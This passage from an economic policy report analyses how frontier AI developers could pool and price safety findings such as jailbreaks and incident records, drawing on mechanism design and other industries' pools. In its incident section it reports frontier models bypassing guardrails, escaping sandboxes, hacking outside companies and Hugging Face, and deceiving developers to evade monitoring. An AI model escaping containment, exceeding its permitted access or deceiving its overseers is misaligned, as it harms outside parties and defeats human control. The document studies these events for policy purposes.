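Comparing reports can also help a pool learn what a finding is worth to each recipient, because vulnerabilities in different models are often related. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) observes that researchers often tell only one developer about a flaw that affects several. When MLCommons tested 39 text models under jailbreak conditions, 35 received lower safety grades than before. But models do not share every vulnerability. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI tested the safeguards of four leading models under identical conditions. It broke the safeguards of two models for under $300 each but did not break those of the other two.

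A developer that discovers a flaw in its own model should therefore raise its estimate that its rivals' models have it too. Jacques Crémer and Richard McLean showed in the 1980s that an auctioneer can use such correlated beliefs to eliminate information rents. The earlier section on public goods outlined the bets this requires, and a two-type example adapted from *The relevance of private information in mechanism design* (Neeman 2004) shows how they work.

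Suppose the holder of a finding could share it with two developers. Each developer gains $3 million from the finding if its model is vulnerable and nothing if it is safe. Each model is equally likely to be vulnerable or safe, but only its developer knows which. Everyone knows that sharing would cost the holder $2.4 million, so the holder should share if at least one of the two models is vulnerable.

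If the types were independent, an efficient pool could collect at most $1.5 million on average, because a vulnerable developer could claim to be safe and still receive the finding half the time. The expected cost would be $1.8 million, so the pool would need a subsidy.

Now suppose each developer believes there is a 2/3 probability that the other has the same type as itself. Developers that report a vulnerability split the holder's loss. A developer that reports being safe pays nothing for the finding but must bet with the holder on the other developer's report. It wins $1 million if the other also reports being safe and loses $2 million if the other reports a vulnerability.

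| Reports | Does the holder share? | Contributions to the holder's loss | Bets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both safe | No | None | The holder pays each developer $1 million |
| One safe, one vulnerable | Yes | The vulnerable developer pays $2.4 million | The safe developer pays the holder $2 million |
| Both vulnerable | Yes | Each pays $1.2 million | None |

A safe developer breaks even on the bet, because it wins 1 with probability 2/3 and loses 2 with probability 1/3. A vulnerable developer that claims to be safe faces the opposite odds and loses 1 on average. It also gets a free finding worth 2 on average, so lying earns it 1. Honesty earns it more, 1.4 after an average contribution of 1.6. Without the bet, lying would earn it 2, so it would lie.

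The holder also breaks even on the bets, since it is equally likely to pay 2 or receive 2, each with probability 1/3. All payments are between participants, so the budget always balances. The pool is efficient, voluntary and truthful. If the bets were twice as large, a vulnerable developer would gain nothing by lying, and the pool could charge it almost all of its gain.

The scheme relies on the holder to take the other side of the bets, which it can do because it has no private information in the example. If the two recipients had to balance the budget between themselves, no scheme could meet all four requirements here. To deter lying, a scheme would have to charge a safe developer at least 0.6 whenever the other was vulnerable. That developer would need compensation when both were safe, but the money could come only from the other safe developer, which would need the same compensation.

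Kosenok and Severinov prove that all four requirements can hold together under two conditions, even when every participant has private information. The first, from Crémer and McLean, is that no type's beliefs about the other participants are a weighted average of the beliefs of that participant's other types. If each participant has two types, the two types' beliefs only have to differ. The pool can then design a bet that is fair for one type and unfavourable for that participant's other types.

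The second condition, identifiability, requires that if the reports follow any pattern other than the one honesty would produce, there is at least one participant whose lies alone could not have caused it. The pool can then direct the money from the bets to such a participant. The two recipients in the example don't meet this condition, because if they disagree more often than they should, either of them could be responsible.

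If both conditions hold, a suitable mechanism exists whatever the participants' gains and losses are, as long as the pool creates value overall. Hellwig points out that the conditions are necessary only in the sense that, if they fail, there is at least one set of gains and losses for which no suitable mechanism exists. A particular pool could therefore still work without them.

### Why developers would be unlikely to accept such bets

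In the example, the bets grow quickly as the correlation weakens. If each developer thought the other had the same type with probability 51% instead of 67%, a safe developer would have to risk at least $8.1 million over a finding worth at most $3 million. At 50.1%, it would have to risk about $76 million. If developers could refuse to pay more than $3 million on a bet, the scheme would fail whenever the probability was below about 53%.

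Larger groups can sometimes reach efficient decisions with limited losses. In one version of Pesendorfer's pollution model, no resident ever has to pay, and residents who report a high cost from the pollution receive compensation only if everyone reports a high cost. When there are many residents, one with a low cost thinks it extremely unlikely that all the others will report a high cost. Exaggerating therefore gains that resident almost nothing, and the decision can still be efficient. But half a dozen frontier developers are far from a large group.

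The organiser must also know exactly what each type believes. If a safe developer in the example thought its rival had a 60% chance of being safe, it would expect to lose 0.2 on the bet and would refuse to join. If it thought the chance was 75%, it would expect to win 0.25 at the holder's expense. Hellwig considers it highly implausible that a mechanism designer would have such precise information.

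Published test results could also weaken the bets. If everyone knows which models resisted a particular attack, a developer may learn little more about its rivals from what it knows about its own model. The bets depend on each developer's private information improving its predictions of the other reports beyond what public evidence allows.

Neeman has a different objection, which applies even if everyone is risk neutral, can afford any loss and agrees on the probabilities. Crémer and McLean's method assumes that a participant's beliefs about the others reveal its own willingness to pay. This assumption fails for a developer that has already fixed the flaw. Such a developer gains nothing from the finding, like a safe developer, but it expects its rivals to be vulnerable, like a developer that still has the flaw. It would lose about 1 on the bet meant for safe developers, so it refuses. If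 the pool exempts it from the bet, every vulnerable developer can claim to have fixed the flaw.

Neeman shows that participants then keep some of their information rents even when their types are highly correlated. For a public good, the probability of provision falls towards zero as the group grows. The loss is small if these mixed types are rare, but they are unlikely to be rare among AI developers. A developer that discovers a flaw has strong reason to fix its own model before discussing the flaw with competitors.

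The recipients could also collude. Suppose one is safe and the other is vulnerable. If both are honest, the safe one loses 2 on the bet and the vulnerable one gains 0.6 from buying the finding, so together they lose 1.4. If both report being safe, the holder pays them 2, which they can split, and keeps a finding that it should have shared. Larger bets make such deals more tempting, and the people negotiating for frontier developers may know one another well.

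A pool could use the correlation more cautiously by testing a finding on the other members' models before setting each recipient's price. If an attack works on most of those models, the next recipient is more likely to need the finding, and that recipient can't change its price by misreporting its own type. This would not guarantee efficiency, but it would narrow the range of plausible gains without forcing anyone to gamble.

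### Severity scales as a basis for payment

A common measure of how serious a finding is could help the pool set prices and settle disputes. In July 2026, after the Fable 5 shutdown, Anthropic published an early draft of the severity scale it was developing with other companies. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and adds up scores on four axes:

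- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available.
- **Breadth** is how many different targets or kinds of attack the technique works for.
- **Ease of weaponization** is how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique.

Graders can raise the level these scores produce but can't lower it. They might raise it, for example, if developers have no quick fix or if the jailbreak becomes more dangerous when combined with another. A finding with no capability gain is automatically CJS-0.

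The scale measures danger to the public, not how much a recipient gains. A critical jailbreak is worth little to a developer whose safeguards already stop it. A pool deciding whether to share has to add up the gains of all the recipients, but none of the four axes counts how many developers' models are affected. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, from Mozilla's bug bounty programme for AI, comes closer to measuring that total, because its severity score rises with the number of models and vendors a technique affects.

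If payments rose with the total score, the discoverability axis would even push them in the wrong direction. A technique that is already public gets the highest score on this axis because any attacker can use it, but developers have no reason to pay much for something they can get for free. A technique that took specialists months to find, and that a trusted reporter has kept secret, scores zero, even though rivals would struggle to find it themselves. A holder could therefore earn more by letting its finding leak.

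Capability gain is more useful, but it changes over time. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbreak that lets a model find Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. In December 2021, when no other tool could find the flaw, the jailbreak would have received a serious rating. Today it would be rated CJS-0, because every scanner detects the flaw. Payments based on capability gain would reward early sharing, which is desirable, but the pool would have to fix the assessment date in advance.

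Small disagreements about severity could also become expensive. Anthropic intends each CJS level to be several times more serious than the one below. If a pool paid $50,000 for a CJS-1 finding and quadrupled the payment at each level, a CJS-4 finding would earn $3.2 million. Moving a finding by one level would change its price fourfold, so both sides would have a strong incentive to argue about borderline cases.

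Developers currently grade jailbreaks of their own models, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that reputation gives them a reason to understate severity. Payments would give a developer contributing a finding a reason to overstate its severity, and the developers paying for it a reason to understate it. A contributor might still accept a low grade if it feared that a high one would attract government attention.

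The Frontier Model Forum proposed a related scale in November 2026. According to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026), it grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, and resembles the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, a standard way of rating software flaws. The Forum's endorsement would make the scale easier for its members to adopt. But these criteria also describe what a jailbreak gives an attacker rather than what a recipient would pay to know about it.

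A severity grade would therefore work better as one input to the price than as its sole basis. The pool could use the grade to identify urgent findings and set a rough price for each class, then adjust that price according to whether the attack works on the recipient's model. The pool would still need a grader that neither buys nor sells findings.

CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, recommends that the US government collect reports of new jailbreaks and assess their severity. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would have an independent clearinghouse do the grading. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the three companies hope to launch a safety standards body by early 2027, without government oversight. If that body graded findings for a pool, its grades would determine how much its founders, among other companies, paid and received.

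## What existing pools show

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum (Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) already exchange findings, and the published terms of their agreement mention no prices. The Forum announced the agreement in March 2025 in *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, after spending about a year with the members' experts and lawyers on its scope and legal protections.

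### A pool without prices

The agreement covers three categories of information. The first is vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks and ways of corrupting a model's training data. The second is threats, meaning attempts to break into or manipulate a model and the people behind those attempts. The third is capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping with a biological weapon or a cyberattack. There is no separate category for incident records, although a record may describe a vulnerability.

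In its May 2026 brief, the Frontier Model Forum lists nine permitted uses for the information members receive. They include strengthening safeguards, designing evaluations, detecting threats and creating synthetic training data to fix a known safety gap. These limits should reduce the competitive loss from sharing, because a recipient may not use a rival's data to make its model more capable in general. But much of that loss remains, since better safeguards can also win customers. A developer that shares a finding would also struggle to check how a rival had used it.

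Under the agreement, each member decides what to share. The published terms set no minimum contribution and no penalty for a member that only receives. Like the barter pool, the agreement gives members nothing to misreport and has no deficit to cover. But it may be inefficient, because a member that would lose by sharing a worthwhile finding has no reason to share it unless it gets something else in return.

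A member that shares its findings may get the other members' findings in return. Suppose each of the six members makes one finding a month, and that member loses 1 by sharing it while each of the others gains 0.5. Each member then gains 2.5 a month from the others and loses 1, for a net gain of 1.5. If the others exclude a member for a year after catching it withholding a finding, that member loses 18. Withholding one finding saves 1, so it is worthwhile only if the chance of getting caught is below about 6%.

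Suppose the chance is 10%, and a member makes an unusually sensitive finding. The expected penalty for withholding it is 1.8, so the member withholds it if sharing would cost more than that, even though the others would gain 2.5. A pool that relies on reciprocity therefore loses the findings that are most costly to share, which may include the most serious ones.

#### What the members have shared

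According to the Frontier Model Forum, by February 2026 its members had exchanged other vulnerabilities and safety protocols besides the jailbreak repositories. The Forum had also used the agreement to develop evaluation datasets and guidance on prompts that could have legitimate or harmful uses in biology and cybersecurity. According to the May brief, the shared information had led to concrete safety and security improvements across the member firms.

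Neither document gives the number or severity of the findings, or names the members that contributed them. A large number would be only weak evidence of full sharing, because a member could hand over hundreds of old jailbreaks and still withhold the one that worried it most.

In February, the Frontier Model Forum planned to try sharing with companies outside its membership, starting with other frontier developers. It was still working on this in May. As of September 2026, the Forum's *Publications* list included no announcement of a new member or of results from such a trial. The founders may be slow to admit others because each earns more in a smaller pool, but the Forum may also have needed time to negotiate legal terms with each newcomer.

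xAI is the most obvious absentee. It does cooperate with the US government, which announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. According to Digital Policy Alert (2026), these agreements also provide for sharing information that helps developers improve their products voluntarily. A developer outside the Forum is therefore not necessarily cut off from everything its rivals have learned, though what it hears through the government depends on what officials may pass on.

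Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reports that these three members now also use the Forum to share information for detecting adversarial distillation, in which a competitor trains a cheaper model on their models' outputs. US authorities estimate that this costs American developers billions of dollars a year in lost revenue, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google team up against unauthorized Chinese model copying*.

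Warnings about copiers are much easier to share than most jailbreaks. A developer that warns the others doesn't have to admit a very embarrassing failure of its own safeguards. It also gains if the warning works, because a cheap copy of any leading model takes customers from all three. Sharing may well bring the developer a net gain, in which case it would share without payment or any promise of reciprocity.

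#### What the pool's existence proves

The impossibility theorems rule out full efficiency, but they all allow a pool that shares some findings. When the holder's loss and the recipient's gain were both uniformly distributed, two developers could capture 84% of the possible gain without a subsidy.

The pool doesn't confirm the theorems either. The Forum could have published the same two updates whether members shared every worthwhile finding or only a tenth of them. To tell these cases apart, an outsider would need to know which findings each member withheld, how much it would have lost by sharing them and how much the others would have gained. An auditor with access to the companies' red-teaming records could list the withheld findings. The losses and gains would be harder to establish, because the auditor would have to rely on the members' own estimates, which they may have reason to misstate.

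### Signs that developers share too little

The AI Incident Database is a public catalogue of harms involving AI. Its founder, Sean McGregor, began work on it in 2018 and hoped that companies and governments would collect and share incident data alongside it. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026) concedes that this has not happened as the founders hoped. Wei and Heim note that most of the top contributors come from civil society.

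McGregor blames product liability, for much the same reason as the legal scholars who warned that plaintiffs could use a developer's own records against it. In March 2026, a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, a verdict that could affect about two thousand similar pending lawsuits. Many companies instead collect user complaints, bug reports and reports of model flaws, which help engineers but don't describe anyone's injury.

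If McGregor is right, part of the loss occurs when a developer writes the record, before it decides whether to share it. If a pool paid only for sharing, the best records might never be written. McGregor recommends that in-house lawyers help turn incidents into engineering requirements without adding to the company's liability. Developers might be able to share those requirements more safely than the incident records, although rivals would learn less about what caused the incidents.

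But the database is a poor test of what developers would share in private. Anyone can read it, including companies that contribute nothing, and a company that contributes informs journalists and plaintiffs as well as its rivals. So even developers willing to exchange records in confidence would have little reason to submit them.

#### Tens of thousands of incidents

Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which frontier models took steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic. The models had bypassed guardrails, hijacked websites and escaped from sandboxes, the closed environments in which developers test them. Many of these incidents were not yet public, which suggests a large stock of unshared findings.

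Part of the explanation is the amount of testing. Developers run hundreds of thousands of tests or more, and some deliberately provoke bad behaviour. For example, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape its sandbox in 1.5% of runs in an experiment where it couldn't solve the task any other way. At that rate, a million such runs would produce 15,000 incidents. The total Mills reported also includes failed attempts, and most of the incidents had caused no known harm outside the companies. A rival would learn little from the ten-thousandth example of the same behaviour, so an efficient pool might share a few examples of each kind and a count of the rest.

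Developers also can't share what they haven't noticed. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that an AI system it was testing had broken out of its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Just over a week later, Anthropic disclosed that systems it was testing had hacked into three outside companies earlier that year without anyone detecting it (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Matias and Zhang (2026) write in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that after OpenAI's incident became known, developers quickly identified similar ones at other firms.

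The timing suggests that OpenAI's public disclosure led the others to search their own logs. If so, a single incident record helped rivals even without a fix, because they learned from it what to look for. In September, OpenAI reported six more cases of unexpected or unauthorised behaviour and promised to publish such reports regularly, according to Global News' *OpenAI reports 6 more AI “misalignment” incidents after Hugging Face breach* (2026). Public reports can do part of a pool's job, and they also reach developers outside the pool. But a company will probably leave out details that would help attackers or plaintiffs, and rivals may need some of those details.

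#### Uneven safeguards

In its July 2026 comparison of four models, FAR.AI found that two were much easier to jailbreak than the other two. If developers shared their findings fully, we might expect their models to resist known attacks about equally well. xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro each broke for under $300. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that $58 was enough to develop an attack that worked on Grok in every field tested, meaning that it succeeded on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in each. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol held, and FAR.AI estimated that finding a universal jailbreak for either would cost more than $14,000 with its tools.

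The gap isn't between Forum members and non-members. xAI is not a member, but Google DeepMind is, and it could have received jailbreaks from both developers that did well. Either those developers withheld something useful or Google didn't act on what it knew.

FAR.AI's explanation points towards the second possibility. Every weakness it found belongs to a known class of attack, and other developers already use defences they have described publicly. Some successful jailbreaks combined pieces that anyone could find online in about fifteen minutes. FAR.AI attributes the strongest safeguards to more than a year of steady investment.

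Weak safeguards can therefore reflect a choice about spending, or about how many harmless requests a developer will block. In that case, sending the developer more jailbreaks would achieve little. A developer that doesn't plan to use a finding has a small gain from it, b_j, so an efficient pool that counted only developers' profits would give little weight to sharing it with that developer. The users and potential victims of the weaker models might prefer a different outcome.

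#### Research that stays inside the company

Developers also leave some safety research unpublished. *On closed-door AI safety research* collects accounts from current and former staff, including one from a former OpenAI employee who wrote that most of the company's safety work is unpublished. It also cites a Financial Times report that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on some "strategic" papers about generative AI.

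The essay suggests that ordinary reasons are more likely than commercial ones to explain most of the unpublished work. Writing a good paper takes time, and small engineering improvements often seem too minor to publish. A researcher at Anthropic described teams weighing how useful a paper would be against the effort of writing it. Among the commercial motives the essay suggests, a developer might want to be known as the only safe company, or to have an advantage if regulation tightens. Information also travels informally between people who work at different companies in the same city, so unpublished research is an unreliable measure of what rivals don't know.

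### Pools among rivals in other industries

Competitors in several other industries have pooled safety or security information for years, and some of these pools include almost every company in the business.

| Pool | Began | Participation | Who runs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) | 1976 | More than two million reports, mostly from pilots | NASA |
| Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS) | 2007 | More than 40 airlines, which operate about 99% of US commercial airline flights | MITRE, a non-profit, for the aviation regulator |
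| Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) | 1979 | Every company that runs a commercial nuclear plant in the United States | The operators |
| Financial Services Information Sharing and Analysis Center (FS-ISAC) | 1999 | About 5,000 financial firms worldwide | The member firms |
| Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS) | 2018 | Eight carmakers in its 2022 study, with data on 47 million vehicles | MITRE, with carmakers and the road safety regulator |

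Companies or their employees contribute to each of these pools for some reason other than selling findings to rivals at negotiated prices, and AI developers often lack that reason.

#### Aviation

In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington flew into a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United had warned its own pilots, but TWA's pilots never received the warning.

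The US aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), responded with a reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to an agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA took over the following year. Wei and Heim call the resulting system, ASRS, the gold standard for voluntary reporting run by an organisation other than the regulator. They note that it earned trust partly because NASA doesn't regulate airlines and can keep reporters anonymous.

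If a pilot breaks a rule by accident and reports it within ten days, the FAA will also usually waive the penalty. In the theory's terms, the waiver is a payment from outside the pool, because it comes from the regulator and no other pilot or airline has to provide it.

Immunity works as a reward for individuals who fear losing a licence. Engineers at AI companies have no such licence, and giving them immunity would not protect their company from losing customers or its reputation. A government could offer developers immunity from its own penalties, but this would motivate them only if they feared those penalties.

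ASIAS is closer to a data pool among companies, since airlines contribute data from their aircraft and safety reports from their staff. The FAA funds the system and has agreed not to use the data to punish the airlines. MITRE removes identifying details. Each airline can compare itself with the industry as a whole but can't see a competitor's record.

Limited competition on safety only partly explains why airlines share data. In 1998, Jean-Claude Bosch, Woodrow Eckard and Vijay Singal studied how airlines' share prices moved after crashes. They found evidence that passengers switch to competitors of the airline that crashed, and some evidence that fear of flying also hurts airlines that compete with it very little. Airlines therefore face the same mixture of shared and private effects as AI developers, which makes the FAA's promise and MITRE's handling of the data look more important in explaining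 why airlines share.

The evidence that pooling prevents accidents is weaker than the evidence that organisations take part. The FAA credits a joint programme with airlines, together with new aircraft and regulations, for an 83% fall in the risk of dying on a US commercial flight between 1998 and 2008. But ASIAS, the data pool, began only in 2007, so it can't explain most of this decline. Voluntary reports also can't show how often a problem occurs, because their number can rise when people become more willing to report it.

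#### Nuclear power

American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) within nine months of the accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979. The institute inspects members' plants, grades them, and circulates lessons from accidents and near misses. The political scientist Joseph Rees titled his 1994 book about INPO *Hostages of Each Other* because operators believed that another serious accident at any plant could threaten the whole industry.

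Federal law also requires every operator in the country to contribute, up to about $158 million per reactor, if the damages from an accident exceed the plant's own insurance. A company with ten reactors could owe $1.58 billion for an accident at somebody else's plant. If a warning from that company lowered the chance of such an accident by 0.1 percentage points, it would save the company about $1.6 million on average, so the company would willingly send it for free. AI developers may suffer if a rival has a serious accident, but they don't have to contribute to the damages.

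Nuclear operators have reasons to act on INPO's criticism as well as to share information. INPO's grades affect the premiums they pay to the industry's mutual insurer, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can shut plants down. INPO criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without much effect. In 1987, the commission shut the plant down after discovering that staff had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent a damning assessment to the utility's board, and the company's chairman and president soon left.

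When INPO began, most of its members were regional monopolies, so they didn't lose customers to a safer plant in another state. From the late 1990s, many states opened their electricity markets to competition, and utilities sold nearly half of the country's reactors. The economist Catherine Hausman found in 2014 that safety did not deteriorate at the plants that changed hands, and that it improved by some measures. Competition doesn't seem to have undone what the industry had learned. But households don't compare reactor safety when they choose an electricity supplier, whereas a business may choose an AI model partly because it is hard to jailbreak.

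#### Cybersecurity

Financial firms pay an annual fee based on their size to belong to FS-ISAC, one of the Information Sharing and Analysis Centers (ISACs). This resembles the simple subscription that works fairly well in large groups when a pool can exclude non-payers. However, the fee pays for access and doesn't reward the firms that supply the best warnings.

Rival companies keep forming information-sharing centres. In May 2026, eight of the largest US communications companies, including AT&T, Verizon and T-Mobile, announced one, according to BriefGlance's *Telecom Giants Unite, Form C2 ISAC to Fight AI-Powered Cyber Threats* (2026).

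A typical warning gives the internet address of an attacker's server or the fingerprint of a malicious file. It may reveal very little about the company that sends it, and keeping it secret wouldn't help a bank attract depositors. The closest equivalent in AI is a warning about a hostile user. Developers should find that easier to share than a jailbreak, which shows that their own safeguards failed.

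Legal protection has not been enough to make many companies contribute. A 2015 US law shields companies from lawsuits and antitrust claims for sharing cyber threat information. The government also set up a free automated exchange, but in 2018 only six organisations outside the federal government were contributing to it, while far more were receiving information. The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general later found that the number of warnings shared through the exchange fell by 93% between 2020 and 2022. This happened mainly because one federal agency stopped contributing, so the fall is weak evidence about private incentives. The small number of private contributors is better evidence of free-riding, but some companies may have preferred to share through an ISAC, whose members they knew.

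An ISAC for AI has taken longer. The White House ordered one in 2025, but in February 2026 a senior official could give no completion date and described an "ongoing policy dialogue", according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). In July the White House announced a different group, in which AI developers and providers of essential services would share vulnerabilities that advanced AI systems discover. These vulnerabilities are in the software of hospitals, banks and energy networks, according to Insurance Journal's *US to Launch AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026). A developer may gain from reporting one because doing so shows how capable its model is.

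#### Carmakers

Self-driving car companies are probably the closest match to AI developers, and they share data reluctantly. In 2025, Hauke Sandhaus and colleagues interviewed employees of these companies about crash data. According to *On closed-door AI safety research*, their main finding was that interviewees regarded safety knowledge as a private competitive advantage rather than a public good. One compared data to gold, because the first company to develop a solution would be first to market. Interviewees also feared that the way a company collects and labels its data could reveal how its system works.

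These are the opinions of a few employees, and they may not match what the companies would do if offered payment. Self-driving car companies may also have a stronger incentive to hoard data than AI developers do, because they can't put a car on the road until they have shown that it is safe, whereas developers of language models have usually been able to launch without such proof.

Ordinary carmakers have been more willing to pool data through PARTS. They supply lists of the safety equipment on each vehicle, which MITRE matches with police crash records. The 2022 study found that automatic emergency braking roughly halved crashes in which a car ran into the one ahead. No single carmaker had enough crashes to measure this as precisely.

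Carmakers lose very little by taking part, because the equipment on a car is hardly secret and they receive combined results rather than one another's data. AI developers could copy this arrangement for statistics, such as how often a type of safeguard fails or how many users attempt a known form of misuse. It would be much less useful for jailbreaks, because a developer usually needs to see the attack itself to fix its model.

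## Giving up one requirement: subsidy, compulsion or incomplete sharing

Most pools in other industries give up one of the four requirements. The aviation regulator pays for the airlines' data pool, federal law requires nuclear operators to help pay for one another's accidents, and carmakers see only combined results. A pool of AI developers would face a similar choice whenever the requirements conflict.

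The pool must find outside money, compel developers to take part, or leave some worthwhile findings unshared. Giving up honest reporting would not help because, by the revelation principle, whatever a pool achieves when its members lie, it could also achieve when they tell the truth.

### Outside money

The formula for the smallest subsidy in a two-party deal adds up (1 − F_2(t))F_1(t) over a range of prices t. This product is the probability that a holder would sell at price t multiplied by the probability that a recipient would buy at that price. A sponsor could therefore estimate the subsidy by offering different prices for similar findings and counting how many developers agree to sell or buy at each price.

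Suppose recipients' gains start at $1 million and holders' losses go up to $4 million. In trials, 30% of holders accept $1.5 million, 60% accept $2.5 million and 90% accept $3.5 million. The shares of recipients willing to pay these prices are 90%, 70% and 40%. Multiplying the two shares at each price gives 0.27, 0.42 and 0.36, which add up to 1.05. Each price represents a range $1 million wide, so the subsidy is about $1.05 million for each finding that might change hands.

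Such trials would produce few observations because there are only half a dozen frontier developers, and a new kind of attack could make the results obsolete. Developers might also answer strategically if they expected the trials to influence later prices.

A subsidy that achieves full efficiency can be poor value. In the earlier example of one jailbreak dataset, the sponsor pays $1.67 million on average. The best rule without a subsidy already captures 84% of the possible gain, so the subsidy adds only $0.26 million to the developers' combined gain. It raises the chance of sharing from 28% to 50%, at a cost of about $7.6 million for each additional dataset shared.

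The developers keep the money, but if raising a dollar of tax costs the economy an extra 30 cents, the subsidy costs society $0.5 million, which is more than the developers gain. The subsidy is worthwhile only if each additional dataset benefits the public by more than about $1.1 million. That seems plausible for a dangerous jailbreak but not for a routine one.

#### Paying for what developers would have shared anyway

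A sponsor could spend less by topping up a fixed price. Suppose the recipient pays $4.5 million for the dataset, the holder receives $5.5 million, and the sponsor provides the difference. The chance of sharing rises to about 30%, from 25% when both face a price of $5 million. But the sponsor pays $1 million each time a dataset is shared, and about five in six of those payments go to datasets that would have been shared without the subsidy. Each additional dataset therefore costs the sponsor about $5.8 million.

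This problem would be worse where developers already share for free, as members of the Frontier Model Forum do. Suppose a developer shares 40 findings a year without payment, and a sponsor's offer of $100,000 per finding raises this to 50. The sponsor spends $5 million to get ten more findings. If it pays only for findings beyond the first 40, it spends $1 million. But if developers know the sponsor will reset the baseline every year, they have a reason to hold findings back. The sponsor could avoid this by paying for kinds of findings developers rarely share now, such as detailed incident records.

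#### Who could pay

Governments are the most natural sponsors because much of the benefit goes to the public. *AI Security Priorities* drew on more than 20 leaders in industry, government and civil society, who ranked information and incident sharing second in importance among possible priorities. It also calls for public investment in security measures that individual companies cannot justify commercially. Some of its authors disclose that they work for a company that sells red-teaming to developers and could profit from such investment. Taxpayers might object to paying some of the world's most valuable companies for information about flaws in their own products.

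Foundations have less money but can act faster. The Forum's AI Safety Fund, which supports independent research, started in 2023 with more than $10 million from four developers and several philanthropists. That would subsidise six datasets at $1.67 million each.

A government could also offer developers information as an incentive to join a pool. *AI Security Priorities* recommends that it share classified threat intelligence with developers. If only pool members received this intelligence, even a developer that expected to lose a little by sharing its findings might join. The intelligence costs little to copy, although each additional recipient makes a leak more likely. But the government would have to withhold warnings from developers that refused to join, and their users would bear some of the risk.

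### Compulsion

If developers could not refuse to take part, the d'Aspremont–Gérard-Varet mechanism would make sharing efficient and balance the budget. Some developers would expect to lose from it, as the low-gain developer did in the three-developer example. A legislature would have to accept those losses, and an agency would have to run a payment scheme based on what each company says a finding is worth.

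A compulsory levy would be less intrusive. In the dataset example, the state could charge the holder and the recipient $0.83 million each, whether or not they join the pool, and use the money to cover the subsidy. Either could still refuse to share. A holder with the highest possible loss would pay the levy and get nothing back, so the scheme is only partly voluntary.

From January 2027, two states will charge developers in this way, though not to buy findings. Large developers operating in New York will have to pay a proportionate share of the cost of administering the RAISE Act, the state's frontier AI law, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Illinois will have a similar charge under its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315), according to the firm's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

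#### What developers must report

These two laws and California's SB 53 also require developers to report certain incidents. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay" (quoted in artificialintelligenceact.eu, *AI Act Documents*). The EU's code of practice sets specific deadlines for the companies that sign it (summarised in Future of Life Institute, 2025).

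| Law | Who receives the report | Deadline | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | An office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Illinois, SB 315 (from January 2027) | The state's emergency management agency and its attorney general | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
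| EU AI Act | The European AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on severity | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

In all three states, the developer must alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The EU code also requires updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The European Commission gained the power to enforce the EU rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

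The state laws cover very few events. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines four kinds of critical safety incident, and the other two states use much the same definition:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), changes them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk causes harm. The law defines such a risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.
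- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke such behaviour don't count.

This list does not include jailbreaks that have harmed nobody or ordinary red-teaming results. Anthropic would not have had to report the technique that led to the Fable 5 shutdown. Nobody died when OpenAI's system broke out of its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, so a duty to report would probably have depended on whether the system had deceived OpenAI in the way the last item describes.

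The EU's definition is broader and includes serious harm to one person's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious damage to property or the environment, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. But it also covers only harm that has occurred, so it leaves out most jailbreaks.

#### Why these laws remove only part of the veto

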